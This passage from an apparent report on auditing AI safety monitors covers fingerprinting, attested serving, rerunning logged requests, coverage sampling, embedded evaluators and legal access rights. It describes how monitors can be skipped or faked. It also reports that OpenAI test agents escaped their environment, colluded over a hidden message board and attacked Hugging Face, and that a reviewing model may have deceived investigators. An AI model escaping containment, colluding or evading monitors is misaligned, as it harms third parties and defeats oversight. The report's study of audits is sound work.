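A model's name is weak evidence of which model or monitor is running. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found in providers' documentation that Anthropic had put Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the replies. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep fixed model versions unchanged, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, so pinning a model version doesn't guarantee that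 the monitor stays the same.

### Fingerprinting the tested system

At the end of the test, the provider hashes the model file, the probe file and a settings file that contains the threshold. It then combines the hashes into one fingerprint:

$$F = H\big(H(\text{model}) \,\|\, H(\text{probe}) \,\|\, H(\text{settings} \,\|\, r)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a secret random number. Without it, someone who knew the rest of the settings file could work out a three-decimal threshold by hashing the thousand or so possible values. The provider can publish $F$ immediately and later show the auditor $r$ and the files. The auditor has to watch the hashing, or the provider could fingerprint files it never used in the test.

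It helps to hash a large model in pieces, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains (a Merkle tree). *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this so that two parties who disagree about one calculation can check the weights it used without seeing the rest of the model.

A fingerprint identifies files, but it can't show which files the live servers have loaded. An auditor can get evidence of that from attested serving or by rerunning logged requests.

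### Attested serving

In attested serving, the live service runs inside an enclave, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the program that produced each reply. Schnabl and colleagues proposed this so users could check that they were talking to the audited model.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to safeguards in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They built the safeguard into a program that handles everything entering and leaving an AI agent, and each signed statement also covered the request and the reply. Running in the enclave made replies and safeguard checks take 25% to 38% longer, and signing added about a tenth of a second. Verification failed every time the team altered the safeguard's code, the statement or the reply.

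But the enclave held only that program. The agent's main model and one of the safeguards, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services, so the statement showed that the program had requested a verdict but not which model produced it. A provider whose probe reads activations would have to put both the model and the probe in the enclave. An attested safeguard can also be weak. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in the team's test.

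### Rerunning logged requests

Providers that serve customers from chips without enclaves can use recomputation instead. The service runs as usual and keeps a record of each exchange, with the text, the score, the flag and the fingerprint $F$. The check then has four steps:

1. Every hour, the provider hashes the new records together and sends the result to the auditor. After that, it can't change a record without the auditor noticing.
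2. The auditor draws records at random. Because the hash has already arrived, the provider can't tidy up the chosen ones.
3. The provider loads those records, and the files that match $F$, into an enclave or onto a machine that the auditor supervises.
4. The auditor reruns each text, compares the new score with the logged one, and checks the logged flag against the threshold.

According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records, while scores that match within a tolerance show that the calculation was right.

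Neither shows when the calculation took place. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) both point out that matching activations prove only that a model could have produced a record. A provider could serve customers all day with the monitor off and calculate the scores at night. Hourly hashes limit this delay to an hour. The provider could shorten it further by committing to each record as it serves the request, as in *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In that scheme, the auditor sends requests as an ordinary user and asks for proof only after the replies arrive. The scheme slows the service by about 1%.

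Most of these methods aim to catch providers that cheat to save money. Karvonen and colleagues argue that faking activations is pointless because the provider would have to run the correct model anyway. That argument doesn't apply to a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. A provider would be more likely to switch off a probe because false alarms annoy its customers than to save money.

The same problem affects *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which produces zero-knowledge proofs for replies from private models. By default, it tolerates errors in up to just under half of the compute. That is strict enough to catch a swapped model but not a skipped probe, which would fall far below the limit. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version and suggests giving them their own fingerprints.

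### Why repeated runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that the size of the group affects how the software splits up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off, produced 80 different replies. An auditor should therefore run the recorded reply back through the model rather than generate a new one.

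The auditor sets the tolerance by measuring how much scores vary between repeated runs on servers they trust. Suppose they score 10,000 requests twice on those servers, under varying loads, and 99.9% of the pairs differ by less than 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.004, a logged score of 0.731 matches a rerun score of 0.733 but not one of 0.690. In a sample of 300 requests, an honest provider would average 0.3 mismatches and would have three or more only about 0.4% of the time. The auditor should therefore recheck a single mismatch and ask the provider to explain three or more.

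The alternative is to calculate the worst rounding error that is theoretically possible. Yao and colleagues found that, for language models, these theoretical limits were 100 to 1,000 times looser than measured ones. Up to 2.4% of their attacks on an 8-billion-weight model succeeded when they relied on the theoretical limits alone, while none succeeded with the measured limits.

Measured limits can also be too loose if they allow for too many kinds of hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of GPU for one model, and their standard test could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting. The test could detect the change when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. The auditor should therefore match the live service's hardware and software, and set a separate limit for each combination.

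Changing the threshold leaves every score the same, so the auditor can detect the change only by comparing scores with flags. Suppose the provider raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.2% of exchanges score between the two. A random sample of 300 exchanges has a 55% chance of containing none of them, so the auditor should draw extra records with scores near the threshold.

### Sampling for unmonitored traffic

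To check coverage, the auditor draws exchanges from all traffic and looks for a monitor score for each one. If 1% of traffic is unmonitored, the chance that 300 random exchanges all miss the gap is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

As with a clean run of black-box tests, 300 exchanges are enough to rule out a gap of about 1%, and ruling out a gap of 0.1% takes 3,000. At 100 million exchanges a day, a 0.1% gap would leave 100,000 unmonitored each day.

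Gaps are unlikely to be spread evenly. One large customer with an exemption might account for 0.5% of traffic, and a sample of 300 would miss that customer 22% of the time. An auditor would be safer drawing a separate sample for each product, region and type of customer. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, which would give an auditor specific figures to check.

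The calculation fails if the provider chooses which log is sampled. If the monitor itself writes the log, adding a record whenever it scores an exchange, every record will have a score, and a sample of three million would find no gap even if a tenth of all traffic never reached the monitor. Hourly hashes don't help, because they prevent the provider from deleting records later but not from omitting them to begin with.

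### Counts that don't come from the monitor

The auditor needs a separate measure of total traffic, and billing records are the easiest to get. If a month's invoices cover 1,000 billion input tokens and the monitor's log covers 970 billion, the provider has to explain the missing 3%. Customers have copies of their invoices, and a provider that left usage off them would lose revenue. But invoices omit free accounts and the provider's own use, and may count repeated or cached text differently from the log. Input tokens are a better basis for the comparison than output tokens because customers know what they sent but, as Guo and colleagues warn, can't check charges for hidden reasoning.

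The auditor can also expose a gap by planting test requests through public accounts, and large customers could plant their own on private routes that the auditor can't reach.

A more ambitious design would take control of the record away from the provider. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could pick any hash and demand the data behind it, and 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreported 0.1% of records. The system was designed for agreements between states, and it requires physical monitoring of the building and a provider that stores all the traffic. For an audit of one company's misuse monitor, a count from the gateway that first receives customers' requests would be far cheaper. The provider runs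 that gateway, so the auditor would have to inspect it.

The crudest check is to measure computing use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe estimating a data centre's total work from sensors such as power meters and comparing it with what the owner declares. The totals may disagree for innocent reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared as $10^{25}$ operations that actually took $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An error that large would easily hide a 1% gap in coverage. Power use also wouldn't reveal whether a probe ran, because a probe adds so little work.

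If a provider won't explain a gap between the counts, the auditor can treat the refusal as evidence against the provider. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing such "adverse inferences" when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

### Showing that nothing else happened

A matching record shows that the monitor scored one exchange, but no collection of matching records can show that it scored every exchange. The "auditor in a box" proposal of July 2026 calls the claim that an exchange was scored a positive commitment and the claim that none went unscored a negative commitment, and it uses different methods for each.

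The box is an open language model running in an enclave. The provider and the auditor sign a plan that specifies the input data, the code and prompts to run, and the permitted output. For a monitor, the plan might have the box compare the gateway's list of requests with the monitor's log once a week and output only a yes or no on whether every request has a score. The provider reveals almost nothing about its customers, and the auditor gets an answer every week without asking for access again.

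The provider can appeal if it thinks a "no" is wrong. It might correct an error in the data and rerun the plan, or propose a second question whose answer would clear it. For example, it could ask whether the unscored requests were automated health checks that never reached the model. A public ledger records each appeal and its outcome, so if a provider keeps revising its data until it passes, the public can see the earlier rejections.

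All of this covers only the positive commitment, because the box can't detect a second gateway that nobody connected to it. For the negative commitment, the proposal relies on a person with broad access to the company's systems, who decides which questions to ask and returns periodically to check that the box is still connected to the live service. The assurance is strongest just after a visit, because a provider could add an unmonitored route the following week and the box would still return "yes".

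The proposal has a working prototype, but it isn't secure. Its public demo lets anyone sign in as either party, and no determined opponent has tried to break it. Because the language model is open, a dishonest provider could also test inputs privately until it found text that makes the model give a wrong answer. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models when the plan runs. For a coverage check, it is simpler to leave the language model out, because the check only has to match two lists and the plan can do that with ordinary code.

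### Requests the provider may not keep

Logs of live traffic contain users' private messages, and some business customers don't allow the provider to store theirs. But providers also have a safety reason to keep logs. Anthropic explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one works, become visible only across many requests.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. The next month, Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 after talks with more than 100 customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI instead chose Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns of misuse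 across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that customers investigate alerts themselves and can choose to share material to appeal a decision. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes one exception: the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

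Without the text, an auditor can't rerun a request. There are several ways around this:

- The provider reruns a random sample in an enclave before deleting the text, and keeps only the number of matches and mismatches.
- The provider keeps the score and a hash of the text, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess short messages. A customer who has the original can supply it later, and the auditor can check it against the hash.
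- The auditor opens a zero-retention account and sends their own requests, whose text they can keep.
- The provider encrypts each record so that only the enclave can read it, as the "auditor in a box" proposal suggests. Its designers accept that this is no longer zero retention, because the records exist and could leak.

The second option suits an arrangement like OpenAI's, where customers already hold the evidence. Coverage is easier to check than identity for these customers, because counting requests and scores doesn't require the text.

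### When to repeat the audit

Test results for a deployed model can go out of date within a year. Facchini asked language models to make investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had a significantly different pattern of bias under the same identifier, and its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini couldn't establish why. The study didn't test monitors, but a probe also depends on the model and serving software, so its results could shift in the same way.

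Different changes call for different amounts of new work:

| Change | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The whole audit, because the activations are different |
| Retrained probe on the same model | The error-rate test |
| Moved threshold | The error counts, using the saved test scores |
| New product, route or customer exemption | The coverage check |
| New chips or serving software | The tolerance measurement and a sample of reruns |
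| New kind of attack | The error-rate test, on examples of that attack |

The first three changes alter the fingerprint $F$. If every log record includes $F$, an automatic check can alert the auditor within an hour. The auditor can then deal with a changed threshold in minutes, because the test requests already have scores. Facchini similarly wants every reply to identify the model version that produced it, and wants changes, rather than a fixed timetable, to trigger new audits.

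The audit contract should also require the provider to announce changes in advance. Facchini found that the standard contracts of six companies did not guarantee such notice for specific models. The companies' published notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where policy and practice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although their policies stated six.

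Some failures happen without a planned change. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A fault in the code that copies activations to a probe could also go unnoticed, with the model, probe and threshold files all unchanged. Rerunning a few hundred logged requests every week would probably catch it and cost far less than another full audit.

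## Auditors working inside the company

An auditor who finds a gap between a monitor's log and the billing records needs to know which product or customer accounts for it. Providers are reluctant to send traffic logs and routing settings outside the company, and an auditor can't question the engineers who run the system through an interface or an enclave. In an embedded assessment, the auditor works in the provider's offices, on its equipment, for weeks or months.

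An embedded auditor could trace a gap in the log by asking the engineer responsible for the gateway and reading the routing file, while an outside auditor would have to send the provider a question and wait for an answer. The weights and logs would stay on the provider's machines. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that embedding allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls.

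### From written approval to employee-like access

AI companies had worked with outside testers for years but kept control over what the testers published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. The contracts made both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions applied. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and made no payment conditional on the results.

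METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked under similar restrictions in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

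In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to growing public concern about AI risk by committing his company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

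Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

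OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its own arrangement falls short, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

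### Five arrangements compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Ongoing since October 2026 | 4 months | Unclear | Unclear | 6 weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then a test of a monitor | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
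| Model internals | Unclear | Not listed | **Yes** | Not listed | Not listed |
| Provider's monitors | Unclear | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Training runs | Monitoring records for the chosen run | Not listed |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; no veto | Two reports | "Learnings and findings" | METR publishes its results | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
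| Redaction | Any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | None, by METR's standard policy | Unclear | Unclear | None, by METR's standard policy | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
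| Possible conflicts | Social ties to AI companies' staff | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Social ties to AI companies' staff | OpenAI approves the embedded staff |

OpenAI's first four assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None targets the monitors that screen customers' requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. All four could succeed without the public learning whether such a monitor covers all customer traffic or how often it misses an attack.

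METR's access at Anthropic seems broad enough to cover those questions, but the two reports METR published on 5 November 2026, based on extensive non-public data, were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Even auditors with an employee's access have to choose what to examine, because six people can't examine everything.

The rules on conversations with staff could greatly affect a safeguard audit. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that one product bypasses the monitor, the assessors could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or they found a log that showed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and they found no log, they could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited their conclusions.

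OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee doesn't run the company, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

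### What Goodfire may examine

Goodfire's work is the most relevant to activation monitors. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

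The published terms don't specify which layers or models Goodfire may read, or whether it may change activations as well as record them. They also don't mention the probes or thresholds that OpenAI uses on live traffic. The stated purpose covers looking for a fault that develops during training, but not measuring a deployed monitor's miss rate.

On these terms, Goodfire is mainly providing a service to OpenAI. An auditor checks whether a provider's claim is true and reports the answer to someone outside the company. Goodfire reports mainly to the people whose work it is examining, so that they can fix problems. This is useful and may well improve safety more than a critical report would, but a customer or regulator shouldn't count it as independent confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards work.

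Mowshowitz also thinks it looks like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

Goodfire could do a real audit with much the same skills and access. OpenAI would have to state a claim about a particular monitor, and Goodfire would need the right to publish the result even if the monitor failed.

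### Proposals for better terms

GovAI sets out seven design questions for an embedded assessment: its scope, how assessors gather information, how long it lasts, when it happens, the terms of engagement, what the assessors disclose and how they escalate a problem. It recommends starting with the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's work lasted six weeks and Apollo Research's four months, so neither meets that standard, though both organisations describe their work as a pilot.

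GovAI's three subjects all concern risks inside the company. An auditor of a customer-facing monitor would also need traffic logs, routing settings and records of how staff handled flags. The case for continuous auditing is at least as strong for these monitors, because a provider can change a threshold at any time.

Apollo Research organises its work around safety claims that evaluators can try to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the four areas it will examine at OpenAI, which OpenAI has put as four claims:

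1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the systems that align or control them.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One logged attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that models haven't attempted it during internal use. Verifying the claim is much harder, because Apollo Research would need to know that the logs cover all internal use and that an attempt would leave a recognisable trace. If the reasoning behind subversion is hard to detect, the absence of flagged attempts is only weak evidence that none occurred.

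METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to a safeguard audit. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can query saved versions of the model and read the model's transcripts and monitoring records. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

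In October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing monitors, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to carry out such an assessment with METR. METR had already found coverage gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. That monitoring system uses activation probes as its first layer, so the new assessment could include a monitor that reads a model's activations. If it does, METR would need either the probe's own scores or a way to switch the probe off.

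The most demanding proposal is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares its five conditions with current practice.

| Condition | How current arrangements compare |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on findings | METR and Transluce take no payment; Goodfire's position is doubtful |
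| Several organisations with different expertise, free to disclose disagreements | OpenAI has four assessors; METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic |
| Open terms and methods, access to the board, and time-limited redactions for a few critical interests | Assessors can describe their terms, but Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed broader redaction rights |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Refusing payment removes one source of pressure |
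| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic promises something similar; OpenAI sets narrower limits |

The letter excludes customers' sensitive data from employee-level access. In a safeguard audit, that would restrict the measurement of misses on real traffic much more than it would the coverage check.

### Six days at OpenAI

An outside team investigated the Hugging Face attack on site at OpenAI, under terms OpenAI set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits between 29 July and 16 August, totaling six days, by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Goyal and colleagues call this investigation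 the only external one of the breach.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions before the work began. They asked which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether agents collaborated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The team could therefore explain in detail what the agents did but not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped them.

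The team depended on OpenAI for its evidence. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that behaved differently. After the team noted this kind of limitation in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

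The researchers then checked the new dataset against the board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although missing pieces of transcript reduced the share they could read to a bit over 90%. Even if all 100 messages had matched, a sample that small could not rule out a gap of about 3%. OpenAI had also supplied both datasets that the team compared.

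The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. The team delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. METR reports that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that the team couldn't rule out deliberate deception. In a later investigation, the auditor could check a sample of the conclusions with a different developer's open model, run on site so that no transcripts leave the company.

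OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the team's private report had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the team's 91-page analysis. The team hadn't seen OpenAI's account and couldn't check its claims.

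The original plan was for two days on site, and the extra visits greatly improved the findings. OpenAI deserves credit for arranging them. But the team couldn't have insisted on them, and a provider with more to hide could have stopped after the first visit.

### Narrow scope, redactions and goodwill

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to how little the assessors are allowed to see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

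The restriction on conversations is probably the more serious of the two for a monitor audit. Engineers know which products have exemptions and which alerts staff routinely ignore, and an auditor may not know which log to request until someone mentions the problem. Employees are less likely to do so if the company will learn about the conversation.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about what they learn informally. These are reasonable rules for a first pilot, but they don't match Altman's promise of employee-like access.

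Control over publication is a problem at Anthropic too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

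Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators because publishing some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors. Embedded evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. The risk of helping attackers or competitors is a good reason to hide a monitor's threshold or examples of attacks that got past it, but a much weaker reason to hide its miss rate, its false alarm rate or the share of traffic it covers. Before the work starts, an auditor should get the provider to agree not to redact those figures.

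Publication delays raise a similar issue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense when assessors find a working way to evade a safeguard, because attackers could copy it. But without a deadline, the provider could keep an embarrassing result private by delaying the fix.

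In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues more broadly against relying on METR, saying that it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

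METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, concluding that those models had plausibly crossed it. METR published this disagreement while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

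The objection about authority is harder to answer, because bank supervisors have legal powers while embedded AI assessors depend on contracts. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with companies. It knew the report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its claims, but an auditor with a guaranteed right of entry wouldn't have had to consider future access when deciding what to publish.

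Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, to many outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. A safeguard audit can use both. The outside auditors have no contract to lose, so they can publish a failure they find through ordinary user accounts without asking the provider. The embedded team can then look for its cause in the logs and settings.

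## What laws and codes let auditors see

The teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI get their access through contracts, so they can see only what each company has agreed to show them. A law could give auditors a right of access that the company can't negotiate away.

Laws on frontier AI may impose three separate duties on a company: to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks; to follow that framework; and to let an outsider check that it does. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor every request for help with a biological weapon. The duty to publish lets the public read the promise, and the duty to follow the framework makes it illegal to exempt a large customer. Without a duty to allow outside checks, such an exemption could still go unnoticed outside the company for years.

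| Rule | Who may check | What they may demand | Does that reach activations or monitor scores? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Access to the model by whatever technical means suit the evaluation | Activations almost certainly, scores probably | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
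| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators whom the company selects | "Adequate" access, information and time | Activations "as appropriate"; no mention of scores | No penalty under the Code itself |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside auditor has a right to | Nothing | No | No penalty, unless the company's own framework promised access |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor whom the company hires every year from 2028 | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Logged scores probably, new activations doubtful | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, if the state sues and wins |

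### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The strongest right of access belongs to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows the office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

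Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, go much further and let the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, every level of access that employees have, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations are a large part of a model's state while it handles a request, so this wording almost certainly covers both reading and steering them.

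Whether the power covers monitor scores is less certain, because it concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model". A provider could argue that a text filter running beside the model is a separate product. That argument would be weaker for a probe, which reads the model's activations on the servers that host it. To get thresholds and traffic logs, the Commission could instead use its power under Article 91 to demand documents and information.

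Two provisions would especially help a safeguard audit. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the access it receives, which matters because sending 20,500 test requests at one a minute would take two weeks. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's activity, so that the provider can't study the test requests. But a monitor's log is part of what an auditor needs to test, and switching it off would produce a configuration that no customer uses. The regulation limits demands to switch off logging to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the Commission could leave the monitor's log running and take custody of it.

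An outside auditor can use these powers only if the Commission appoints it as an expert. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against Apollo Research, METR and the other organisations with the most experience inside these companies, though it doesn't automatically exclude them. A provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

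*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently withholds access to its model or gives misleading answers to requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence that the provider broke the law.

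These powers are broad, as the law firm CMS noted in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) after the Commission published a draft regulation. But the Commission doesn't have to use them. It could evaluate many models for dangerous capabilities without ever measuring a misuse monitor's miss rate.

### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

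The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and expects both company staff and independent outsiders to evaluate them. Evaluators should receive "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw outputs, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

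The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An auditor could argue that access to activations is necessary because recomputing a probe's score requires them, and the provider could reply that the score is enough. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels.

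The Code is more specific about time. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Anthropic's published probe guards.

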